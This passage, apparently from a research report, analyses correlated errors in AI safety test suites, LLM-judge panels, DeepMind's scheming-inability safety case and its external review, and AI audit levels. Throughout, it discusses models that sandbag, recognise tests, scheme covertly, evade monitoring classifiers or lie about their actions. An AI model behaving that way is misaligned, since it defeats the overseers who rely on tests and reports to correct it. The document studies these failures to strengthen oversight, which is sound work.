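| By one checker | 41.2% | 44.0% |
| By one tester | 47.2% | 49.3% |
| By a checker and a tester, if independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |
| By a checker and a tester, according to the model | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| By two checkers, according to the model | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| By two testers, according to the model | 28.2% | 32.9% |

In Program 1, the combination did slightly worse than it would have if the two methods' errors were independent. In Program 2 it did better, because the methods had different weak points. Testers missed one fault 94% of the time and checkers missed it 15% of the time. For another fault, the rates were 28% for testers and 81% for checkers.

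The figures for pairs are calculated from the miss rates of individuals, since nobody in the experiment worked in pairs. They therefore depend on the model's assumption about each single fault. With only eight faults per program, the difference between the two programs could also be partly due to chance.

The mixed pair did better than either matched pair in both programs, even in Program 1, where the covariance was slightly positive. Littlewood and colleagues prove that this always happens when the two methods have different difficulty functions and applying either one twice would leave the same number of faults. Adding a second method can therefore be a better use of time than repeating the first, even if the two are not fully independent.

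Their data also suggest a way to predict the overlap in a new program. Some of the faults involved labels for a train's route over sections of track. Checkers missed 70% of these and testers missed 29%. For the other faults, checkers missed 33% and testers missed 55%. Within each group, the covariance between checking and testing was almost zero. A tester who knows roughly how common each kind of fault is can therefore estimate the joint miss rate from four average miss rates, without a separate figure for every fault. This worked well for these 16 faults, but the researchers call it a surprise and don't claim that faults in other programs will divide so neatly.

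#### From faults to unsafe models

The same mathematics applies to AI tests, with unsafe models in place of faults. In the example with 200 unsafe models, both modules are certain to miss the same ten, and each module has a 5.3% chance of missing each of the other 190. The covariance of about 0.043 raises the joint miss rate from 1% to 5.3%.

Two modules could also miss fewer unsafe models together than they would if their errors were independent. Suppose half of all unsafe models do harm openly and half hide it. Module A, which sends harmful requests, misses 1% of the open ones and 19% of the hidden ones. Module C, the deception probe, misses 19% of the open ones and 1% of the hidden ones. Each module still misses 10% overall, but together they miss 0.01 × 0.19, or 0.19%. If 20% of models are unsafe and each module passes 95% of safe ones, a model that passes both has about a 0.05% chance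 of being unsafe.

This is the best argument for combining tests on outputs with tests on internals, but the numbers are invented. In the UK AI Security Institute's auditing game, the deception probes did point to Cedar, a sandbagging model that had fooled the people reading its transcripts. One such model is enough to show that the two methods can have different weak points, but not how often they do.

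### The effective number of tests

Testers sometimes need a single figure for how much a set of related tests is worth. The effective number of tests is how many statistically independent tests would carry the same information. If every pair of k tests has the same error correlation r, it is

k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

The formula comes from survey research, where people from the same household tend to give similar answers. The average of k independent measurements varies less as k grows. If each pair of measurements has correlation r, the variance of the average is 1 + (k − 1)r times what it would be if they were independent, and dividing k by this factor gives the effective number of measurements. Nine tests therefore count as nine if r = 0 and as one if r = 1.

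Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to AI models that act as judges. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli gave them 1,000 such questions, each of which 100 people had already answered, and counted a judge as wrong if it disagreed with the most common human answer. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the effective number of judges was

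9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

A majority vote of all nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, while the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. Kohli estimated that a majority vote of independent judges with similar individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if they had been independent.

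Agreement between the judges was also much weaker evidence of a correct answer than it seemed. They gave the same answer to 319 questions, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. If their errors had been independent, only about 0.02% would have been wrong. N-version programmers had made a similar mistake when they proposed treating an output as correct if two separately written programs agreed on it.

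#### Attempts to make the judges less alike

Kohli tried several obvious remedies:

- Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the possible answers and adding some randomness each left the effective number at about 2.2.
- Having the judges reason in writing before they answered lowered it to 1.9.
- Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families also gave 1.9. The most closely related pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies.

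People did better. Their samples of ten answers had an effective number of roughly four to six, though this estimate treats all the people as interchangeable.

Some of the questions were ambiguous, so a judge's "error" may have been a reasonable minority opinion. But on the 179 questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. When Kohli had them choose the better of two AI responses, which is closer to what graders do in safety tests, they were equivalent to 2.0. These judges are no longer the newest models, and none of them was looking for harmful answers, so testers should measure the correlation for their own graders instead of using the 0.391 figure.

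As k grows, the formula approaches 1/r, which is about 2.6 here. Kohli concludes that no panel of current models can exceed this limit. That holds only if the errors of any added judges are as correlated with the others' as those of the first nine were. If the average correlation were 0.2, nine judges would be equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

#### What the formula can't do

The effective number measures how steady an average is, and a tester can't use it to calculate how many unsafe models pass every module in a set. If ten modules each miss 10% of unsafe models, with the same common cause as before, the correlation between any two modules' errors on unsafe models is 0.043/(0.1 × 0.9), or about 0.47, which makes the effective number 1.9. A tester might then calculate that the ten modules together miss 0.1^1.9, or about 1.3%, of unsafe models. The true figure is 5%, because ten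 of the 200 unsafe models pass every module. A common cause like this matters most in the rare cases where every module fails, and a tester can learn little about those cases from an average correlation.

The formula also treats every pair of tests as about equally related. Kohli's correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, but a second method that doesn't need this assumption gave almost the same result. The assumption would be less safe for a mixture of module types. For example, four versions of module A might correlate strongly with each other but weakly with a probe, and a single average wouldn't show which module was worth keeping.

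### Common causes in AI safety tests

Four common causes are likely to affect modules like A to D. Changing the access level helps with only some of them, so testers who want to remove one have to know where it comes from.

| Common cause | How it makes modules err together | What a change of access level does |
|---|---|---|
| Shared prompts | No module includes the input that sets off the bad behaviour. | Does not remove it. A probe reads activations only on the prompts that testers choose. |
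| Shared judge | The same grader misses the same kind of harm in every module that uses it. | Removes it if a probe's score replaces the grader's verdict, unless the grader also labelled the probe's training examples. |
| Evaluation awareness | The model behaves well whenever it recognises a test. | Removes it only in part. White-box testers can look for awareness and suppress it, but may not succeed completely. |
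| Shared training data for probes | Several probes learn the same wrong sign, such as falsehood instead of deception. | Removes it if a black-box module replaces one of the probes. Reading another layer with the same examples does not. |

Shared prompts are the easiest cause of related errors to overlook, because a probe and a grader seem so different. In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment, white-box tools missed a bias towards Anthropic's staff, probably because the prompts were general and didn't mention Anthropic. Testers can address this by using new inputs. More access can help them find these, for example by letting them search with gradients or read the training data.

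Testers can sometimes avoid relying on a shared judge without more access to the model. In module B, they can check automatically whether the model broke into the server instead of using an AI judge. In module D, testers fine-tune the model but reuse B's tasks and scoring, so a scoring error would affect both modules.

Evaluation awareness may make adding module C less useful than testers expect. A model that recognises a test may do the task honestly, so there may be no deception for the probe to find. The model would then pass both A and C because it recognised the test.

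#### Shared weaknesses in training methods

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked similar questions about methods for making models safe, rather than testing them. They considered ten safety measures that each fail with a probability of 10%. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail is one in 10 billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, it is still 10%.

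They then compared seven methods against seven conditions that might make them fail. Three of the methods train a model on feedback from people, from another AI model, or from a supervisor weaker than the model itself. They judged that all three could fail under the same five conditions, including one in which the model learns early in its development to fake good intentions. Combining these three would therefore give much less protection than combining three methods with unrelated weaknesses.

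Dung and Mai judged representation engineering, which includes steering, vulnerable to only two of the seven conditions: early deception, and training whose effects carry over to new situations in dangerous ways. Both conditions also threaten the three feedback methods. Adding a method that works on a model's internals would therefore make a set of safeguards more varied but still leave it vulnerable to a deceptive model.

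These are theoretical judgements, which the two philosophers and AI researchers call exploratory and uncertain, and their comparison did not include safety tests. But testers can easily copy the method. Before running a set of modules, they can list the conditions under which each would wrongly pass a model, then look for conditions that all the modules share.

### When a new monitor adds something

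Mahran gives a stricter rule, under which a new monitor is worth adding only if it separates two cases that no existing monitor separates. A case is anything a monitor might have to judge, such as a transcript.

Suppose one monitor reports whether an agent gave a harmful answer, and another reports whether it deleted files. A developer adds a third that raises an alarm only if the agent did both. The third adds no information, because its result can be worked out from the first two. Comparing the monitors in pairs would not show this, because the third gives different results from each of the others. A monitor that reports whether the agent copied its own weights would add information, because it would distinguish between cases that have the same results on the first two.

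By this rule, running the same judge again adds nothing, because it still can't tell apart any cases that it couldn't before. Repeats can reduce random errors, however. Suppose a judge can detect a harm but misses it one time in five at random. Running it three times and counting any alarm as a detection would cut the miss rate from 20% to 0.2³, or 0.8%. Under Mahran's theory, this isn't a gain in what the judge can distinguish. If the judge can't detect the harm at all, repeats won't help.

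The rule is also only a minimum requirement. A monitor that separates long answers from short ones may draw a distinction no other monitor draws, but length may have nothing to do with safety.

Mahran adds that when a model is trying to hide something, the source of the information matters. An explanation of the model's reasoning, in text the model controls, doesn't give testers an independent source, however deeply they analyse it. A system log that the model can't write to is an independent source, and so is a probe to the extent that the model can't shape the activations the probe reads. Testers also have to compare the sources. If a model reports that it opened one file and the log shows three, testers will catch the lie only if they check the report against the log.

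### Measuring the overlap

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that when failures may not be independent, someone has to estimate how closely they are related, and that this is hard. For AI tests, the direct method is to collect models known to be unsafe, find those that pass one module, and run the second module on them.

Suppose researchers build 100 unsafe models, ten of them pass module A, and module C catches all ten. This is limited evidence that C catches what A misses, because if C missed 26% of such models, it would still have about a 5% chance of catching all ten. The result shows, with 95% confidence, only that C's miss rate among unsafe models that pass A is below 26%. If A's own miss rate really is 10%, the joint miss rate could be as high as 2.6%. In a group of models in which 20% are unsafe, the risk that a model passing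 both modules is unsafe could then be as high as about 0.7%, compared with the 0.3% that comes from assuming independence.

To justify multiplying the two ordinary miss rates, the researchers would need to bring the limit for C down to 10%. That would take 29 models that A misses, and C would have to detect every one. At A's miss rate, the researchers would have to build about 290 unsafe models to get those 29. For comparison, Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with planted behaviours for their tests.

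This check gets harder as the modules improve. If A and C each miss only 1% of unsafe models, it requires about 300 models that fool A, and so about 30,000 unsafe models in all. Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion about software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They found that at very high reliability, experiments can't justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

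The unsafe models also have to resemble the ones the developer is worried about. If the researchers build models that lie about a secret but behave the same in tests as in use, module C may catch all of those that pass module A. That result wouldn't be evidence about models that can detect when they are being tested, because the experiment left out this common cause of errors in both modules.

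## Which safety claims a pass can support

After a clean run of module A, a developer could say that the model gave no harmful answers, that it rarely gives them, or that it is safe to use. Each claim needs more assumptions than the one before.

### Five claims of rising strength

Suppose X is the act of breaking into a company's server. The table lists five claims a developer might make about X, from easiest to hardest to support.

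| Claim | Modules that bear on it | What a black-box pass still has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| The model did not do X on these inputs. | A and B | The graders recognised X whenever it happened, and the records show which version and settings the testers used. |
| The model rarely does X on inputs like these. | A, with many inputs chosen at random | Future inputs will come from the same mix, and the model behaves the same in use as under test. |
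| The model cannot do X. | B, then D | The testers drew out as much skill as anyone else could, the model was not sandbagging, and the tasks resemble the real activity. |
| Nothing inside the model disposes it to do X. | C, and A repeated with steering | Any such disposition would have shown in the outputs on the inputs tested. |
| The deployed system will not cause harm through X. | A to D, plus tests of the filters, tools, permissions and human oversight | The tested model is the one in use, nothing around it adds to what it can do, and the testers thought of every important route to harm. |

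The assumptions in the first row apply to the other rows too, because graders who miss break-ins would make every kind of pass unreliable.

A developer who claims that a model cannot do X should also state the time, tools and help the model had when it failed, and limit the claim to those conditions. A model that fails alone in an hour might succeed in a week with a skilled user.

Although the claims get harder to support, the later ones don't always imply the earlier ones. A model might be able to break into servers but not be inclined to, or it might keep trying and always fail. A deployed system could be safe even if its model is able and inclined to break into servers, for instance because the model runs on a computer with no network connection. A developer can therefore base a safety argument on what the model can't do, what it isn't inclined to do, or the barriers around it.

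A confirmed break-in shows that the model can do X. But break-ins could still be rare, and the deployed system could still be safe if it has a barrier that would have stopped the attack.

### DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published one about scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that a model's developers did not intend. They argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm in this way when DeepMind used it internally. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed the argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. In their account, it has three steps:

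1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled people and at least basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks that level of stealth, or it lacks sufficient situational awareness.
3. It therefore could not cause severe harm by scheming, even if it were misaligned.

Stealth is the ability to get around oversight without anyone noticing. Situational awareness, as DeepMind describes it, includes knowing facts about language models and about how people are using the model itself, applying those facts, and looking for more.

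DeepMind infers what the deployed system won't do from what the model can't do "even if it were misaligned." The argument therefore doesn't require DeepMind to show that nothing inside the model disposes it to scheme.

The argument also requires only one of the two inabilities, so it can still hold if the tests are wrong about the other. But a common cause such as sandbagging could make both sets of tests wrong at once, and the second inability might then add no protection.

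DeepMind supported the first step by comparing models with employees. It reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company or taking it over, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to do either.

#### The tests and their results

For the second step, DeepMind used proxy tasks, which stand in for the real activity that a safety claim is about. Five tested stealth:

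| Stealth test | What it involves | Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues' view |
|---|---|---|
| Cover your tracks | Finding a chance for sabotage, then changing or deleting the traces | Especially valuable, because it combines several skills |
| Classifier evasion | Wording forbidden content so that a monitoring system misses it | Informative, because the model faces an active monitor |
| Strategic rule-breaking | Covertly breaking rules in a long task | Of limited value, because a model could also fail through poor planning |
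| Oversight pattern | Evading oversight | Weak evidence about stealth |
| Decision sabotage | Influencing a person's decision without detection | Mainly a test of persuasion |

Eleven more tasks tested situational awareness. In nine, the model had to notice that it couldn't finish its work unless it changed a configuration file. The other two involved repairing a broken tool and finding information in logs.

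As with module B, a low score counted in the model's favour. DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than people on the stealth tasks and failed the situational-awareness tasks. The results were less reassuring for decision sabotage, where current models swayed people's decisions without detection 35–56% of the time.

DeepMind also published a list of reasons for doubting its own argument:

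- A model might not need stealth if it worked faster than people could follow, or wrote code too complex for them to understand.
- Models might have more opportunities to cause harm than employees do.
- Oversight of models might be weaker than oversight of people, because of the amount of code to review or because closer oversight costs money.
- The tasks might be too hard or too specific. A model that fails them could still manage an easier kind of sabotage.
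- Scores might be too low because of poor elicitation, sandbagging or evaluation awareness, and better supporting software might raise them later.
- The human scores used for comparison came from very few people and were noisy.

### What the outside reviewers concluded

The six reviewers each worked on the case for about one day a week over three months. For each set of test results, they asked how much more likely those results would be if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false.

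They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks such stealth in deployment. They rated the corresponding claims about situational awareness the same way.

The reviewers gave no probabilities because they considered them too subjective, but invented ones can show how one result supports two claims so differently. Suppose someone starts out thinking a model is equally likely to have or lack the situational awareness that matters in deployment. Suppose also that a model without it would fail DeepMind's tests 95% of the time, while a model with it might still fail 60% of the time because it uses tools badly or learns about its situation only over several sessions. Seeing the model fail would then raise the probability that it lacks the awareness from 50% to only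 about 61%.

The narrower claim is that the model doesn't reliably change configuration files to get around limits. A model that did this reliably might pass the tests only 10% of the time, so a pass would raise the claim's probability from 50% to about 90%.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues counted the eleven situational-awareness tests as about three, because nine of them test the same ability. They based this figure on what the tasks involve rather than calculating it from how often the tests err together. Only two of the five stealth tests, on covering tracks and evading a classifier, gave meaningful support to DeepMind's claim. The reviewers thought the results on oversight patterns and decision sabotage counted weakly against it.

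#### Whether severe harm requires great stealth

The reviewers also rejected the first step of the argument. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In each case, an organisation accepted one bad change and its ordinary checks failed, even though nobody had hidden anything.

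The CrowdStrike case is a better counterexample than Knight Capital, whose loss was too small to meet the reviewers' definition of severe harm. They defined it as more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. Even the CrowdStrike failure might not meet the standard in another DeepMind paper, which refers to incidents that "significantly harm humanity".

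Both cases were accidents, but a scheming model could make a damaging change look like an ordinary mistake. DeepMind's claim that a model would need great stealth to cause harm is therefore doubtful when the harm takes a single step. It is more plausible for a plan with many steps, such as gradually taking control of a company's systems, because people could discover and stop the model along the way.

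Some of the reviewers' other examples don't involve scheming. In one, an engineer gives a coding agent too many permissions, a colleague approves its faulty change, and the change causes an outage for hospitals and airlines. DeepMind's argument concerns only scheming, so this example doesn't refute it. But the headline claim in DeepMind's diagram was that the model could not cause severe harm even if misaligned, and it didn't mention scheming. Someone who read only that claim could think DeepMind had ruled out far more than it had.

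#### Whether behaviour can show that an ability is absent

The most general criticism is that DeepMind's tests record what a model does on certain tasks, while DeepMind's safety claim is that the model lacks an ability. A model that left the configuration file alone may not have understood its situation, or it may have understood and chosen not to act. Mahran's theory implies that a low score can't rule out the second possibility.

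Ruling out sandbagging is especially difficult in tests of situational awareness, because a model needs some situational awareness to recognise a test and deliberately underperform. If DeepMind assumes that its model isn't sandbagging because it lacks situational awareness, it is assuming what the tests are supposed to show. According to the reviewers, DeepMind took no measures against sandbagging and did not examine the model's internals. Because DeepMind had the weights, it could have fine-tuned a copy on similar tasks, as in module D, or steered the model and repeated the tests.

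The reviewers add that black-box tests alone can't justify a decision with such high stakes, partly because tests are limited in how low a failure rate they can show. They cite *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) for this, but Robin Bloomfield is an author of both works, so the two aren't independent opinions.

#### The case for DeepMind's approach

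DeepMind had already published about half of the doubts the reviewers listed. The reviewers praised DeepMind for making the tests public and for being unusually open about the argument's structure and weaknesses. They described the gaps as typical of the field.

Their standard may be too strict for DeepMind's purpose. They treated the document as grounds for deploying the model, but couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it that way or had meant it as exploratory research. Unanswered doubts about sandbagging are a serious gap in a deployment decision, but a research paper can reasonably list them without resolving them.

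The reviewers also did not present evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro was sandbagging. To pass by deception, the model would have had to recognise several kinds of test and fail them convincingly, and when researchers told models to underperform in secret, they often caught them. That makes DeepMind's conclusion more plausible for a model with weak skills, but this defence weakens as models improve. The reviewers point out that developers are working to increase many of the abilities that the argument assumes a model lacks, so a safety case of this kind should state what would make it expire.

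DeepMind clarified its main claim for the reviewers before they began and could comment on a draft of their paper. The main text of the reviewers' paper doesn't report a response from DeepMind.

### The dispute over behavioural evidence

The same disagreement has come up in AI governance, over what evidence regulators should accept. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that laws and guidelines increasingly depend on claims that tests of behaviour can't establish. They call a safety claim "fragile", even if it is true, when an independent party can't reproduce the check or the evidence doesn't justify the conclusion.

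They consider behavioural tests sufficient for showing that a model has a capability and for measuring bias or robustness. They don't consider these tests sufficient for showing that a model has no hidden objective or doesn't deceive, because a model that hides an objective during testing produces the same record as a model without one. Their comparison of claim types doesn't cover the claim that a model lacks a capability, which is what DeepMind was trying to show. Elsewhere, they accept behavioural tests for showing narrow limits on capability, but not for showing limits on catastrophic capability.

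One objection is that aviation and medicine also rely on safety cases and probabilities. Seth and Sankarapu reply that physics and chemistry limit what aircraft and medical devices can do, and that engineers understand their failures better than anyone understands the failures of advanced AI.

#### A proposed test with internal evidence

Seth and Sankarapu don't think that tests on internals are ready to fill the gap alone. They propose a voluntary trial in which a developer makes a specific claim, such as that its model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons. It would support the claim with ordinary refusal rates and three kinds of internal evidence:

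- A probe has to recognise from the activations whether a prompt is the kind that the model should refuse.
- Activation patching, which replaces activations at one place in the model with those from another input, has to identify parts of the model that refusal depends on.
- A comparison of the model before and after safety training has to show that this internal structure appeared during the training.

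An independent verifier would repeat the work on secure hardware and publish the result even if the check failed. The probe would need an AUROC of at least 0.95, and the developer couldn't negotiate a lower minimum. This is demanding, since the median was 0.908 in Hollinsworth and colleagues' experiment with models that denied their hidden goals. Seth and Sankarapu think that probes and smaller-scale patching are feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion weights, but that full patching on models with more than 405 billion is not.

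The trial would test a weaker claim than their argument requires. Each claim in the trial must be that a model reliably does something in a given context, and a verifier must be able to check it on a set of examples. This is close to claiming that a model rarely does X on inputs like these. Evidence from the model's internals could make it more credible that the model will keep refusing on new prompts, but it wouldn't establish that the model has no hidden objective.

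Seth and Sankarapu accept that internal tests could become fragile evidence too, because a probe can give the same result every time without measuring what the model uses to make decisions. They hope that three kinds of evidence will be harder to fool than one. Combining them helps only to the extent that they don't share a weakness, such as using the same unrepresentative prompts.

#### The argument for black-box access

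In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) ask which access auditors most need if a company won't give them everything. They compare access to the training data, the training procedure, the model's design without its weights, and the finished model, and conclude that auditors should at least be able to send the finished model inputs of their choice and see its outputs.

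Their main reason is that the same training data, procedure or design can produce many different models. Documents can reveal a likely problem, but finding out what a particular system does requires examining the finished model. Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing it and inspecting every part.

Black-box tests let a company protect its trade secrets and let auditors try unusual situations before anyone meets them in use. Auditors can also use the same test on models with different designs and repeat it cheaply.

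But black-box access leaves out other evidence. Around 2017, Facebook began counting emotional reactions five times as much as likes when it ranked posts in its News Feed. The company's data scientists didn't find until 2019 that posts provoking angry reactions were disproportionately likely to include misinformation. An auditor who had seen the ranking rule could have questioned it earlier. Cen and Alur also note that an auditor can't learn from outputs alone what developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

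They overstate one advantage of black-box audits. They write that employees could give false answers in an audit of a company's hiring, whereas the results of a black-box audit are guaranteed to match how an AI system behaves in practice. That claim is reasonable for a simple program that scores job applications, but not for a language model that can recognise a test, as the experiment that changed o3's written reasoning showed.

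Cen and Alur disagree with Seth and Sankarapu less than their papers' titles suggest. Black-box access can be necessary for any meaningful assessment but insufficient to support a particular claim.

Cen and Alur also suggest treating an audit as a statistical test, with a starting presumption that one side has to overturn. The regulator's choice of presumption can decide the outcome. If the regulator presumes that a model is safe until tests show otherwise, the presumption holds after a clean run of 1,000 requests, but it would also hold after a clean run of ten. If the regulator presumes that the model fails on at least one in 1,000 requests, the developer needs about 3,000 clean trials to reject that, by the rule of three. The second presumption gives the developer a reason to test more, while under the first, extra tests can only hurt the developer's case.

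#### Evidence from design and process

Bloomfield and Rushby, whose background is in engineering critical systems such as aircraft controls, argue that testing alone is enough only for everyday risks. Engineers of critical systems also rely on a nearly complete understanding of how their designs work, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for today's AI. They propose reducing how much people have to trust the AI, mainly by surrounding it with simpler components called guards.

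Suppose a model recommends doses of medicine, and an ordinary program rejects any dose above the limit in a fixed table. Engineers can check the program thoroughly, and it blocks a dangerously high dose whether the model was mistaken, deceptive or badly tested. The program can't stop a dose that is below the limit but wrong for the patient. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that such guards require a clear definition of what counts as unsafe, and that some need AI to interpret their surroundings. Both problems are severe for a chatbot, because no fixed table lists every harmful reply.

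*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) divides the traditional safety process into eight steps, including describing the system's surroundings, identifying hazards, and checking that the safety requirements deal with those hazards. Testing is part of a later step, which verifies that the finished system meets the requirements. The paper states that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure of verification, and that all of the failures came from inadequate requirements. It blames the fatal Boeing 737 crashes on a failure to deal with the danger of a single faulty sensor. Similarly, an AI model could pass every test module and still cause harm through a hazard that nobody had listed.

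They also object to judging a model's safety apart from its use. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but certifies software only as part of a particular aircraft. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) argues that attention has shifted from the safe use of AI to "safe AI", and that this is the opposite of what is required.

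Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues applied the same reasoning to DeepMind. They wanted evidence that the company controls changes to a model after testing, protects its testing software from the model, and has people with the authority to stop a release. None of modules A to D can provide this evidence. For example, a developer could pass all four and then change the model before releasing it.

Seth and Sankarapu agree with Bloomfield and Rushby that behavioural tests are insufficient for the highest risks. Seth and Sankarapu would put more effort into examining the model, while Bloomfield and Rushby would put more into the system around it. Guards around the model are more useful when a product has a narrow job and unsafe actions are easy to define. For a general-purpose agent with wide permissions, unsafe actions are much harder to list, so evidence about the model itself matters more.

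### What laws and proposed audits require

Seth and Sankarapu assessed 21 laws, guidelines and other frameworks. In their seven main examples, the accepted evidence consists of tests of behaviour, documents or both. They rated three of the 21 red, meaning that independent checkers don't generally have the access that verification would take:

- **California's SB 53** requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a report on how they assess catastrophic risks, and to report critical incidents within 15 days.
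- **California's SB 1047**, which the governor vetoed, would have required an outside safety assessment before release and a way to shut a model down.
- **Parts of the EU AI Act** concern high-risk systems. Article 14 expects the people who oversee such a system to be able to "correctly interpret" its output.

The paper's argument that such laws "demand" proof of a model's inner properties depends on its interpretation of the laws. It notes that SB 53 accepts a developer's own report as evidence, which an outsider can read without any access to the model. It rates SB 53 red because it infers that the report is meaningful only if the developer can establish things such as the absence of hidden objectives. If the law is about disclosure, a developer can comply without establishing that. The problem arises when a customer or official treats the report as proof that the model is safe.

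The EU example is also debatable. Seth and Sankarapu complain that Article 14 sets no standard for how accurate the interpretation must be, so a developer could offer a diagram that doesn't reflect what the model computed. But some outputs can be interpreted correctly without looking inside the model. If one in five past patients with a risk score of 7 developed an infection, a doctor can use the score without knowing how the model produced it. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of their 21 entries against the primary legal texts, so their ratings are better as a guide to the problem than as legal advice.

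They regard Singapore's AI Verify as the best match between claims and evidence. It combines a questionnaire with tests for properties such as robustness and bias, and outsiders can repeat the tests through an interface. It doesn't try to show that a model has no hidden objectives.

Some laws rely on less than black-box access. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly independent bias audit of software that helps employers choose staff. According to Cen and Alur, the auditor normally has to use records of past decisions, and may use invented applications only if the records are insufficient. An audit of past records can show how a tool treated past applicants but not how it would treat applicants unlike them. The rules also don't specify whether the audit covers the software alone or the whole hiring decision.

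#### Four levels of audit

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, defines four levels of assurance meant to show how much confidence an audit deserves. Auditors have more access at each higher level.

| Level | Typical access | Example of a conclusion | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Interface access to several versions, with chain of thought and token probabilities; a few private documents | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. | Skills that take sophisticated elicitation to bring out; anything the company hides |
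| 2. Moderate | Some model internals, samples of training records, internal safety cases, staff interviews | The company's capability tests gave the same results when auditors repeated them, and it followed its release rules. | Problems in areas the auditors didn't sample; secret training runs |
| 3. High | Weights of all models, training data, continuous monitoring | The company carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size. | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
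| 4. Very high | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, inspections at short notice | The company kept to agreed limits on fine-tuning, even allowing for attempts to cheat. | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues describe the first level's interface access as black-box, although token probabilities would make it grey-box on Casper and colleagues' scale. They recommend the first level as a minimum for all advanced AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that a first-level audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a second-level audit $1 million or more. They considered the two highest levels not yet feasible.

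A company that shortened the example conclusion for the first level to "auditors confirmed that the model cannot help with cyberattacks" would be making a much stronger claim than the audit supports.

The levels mostly measure protection against deception by the company, not by the model. An honest company could give auditors everything it has and still not know that its model behaves differently when tested. Auditors would use model internals to look for sandbagging from the second level up, and would study them in depth at the third. Even at the third level, Brundage and colleagues list unknown weaknesses in the best alignment techniques as a remaining uncertainty.
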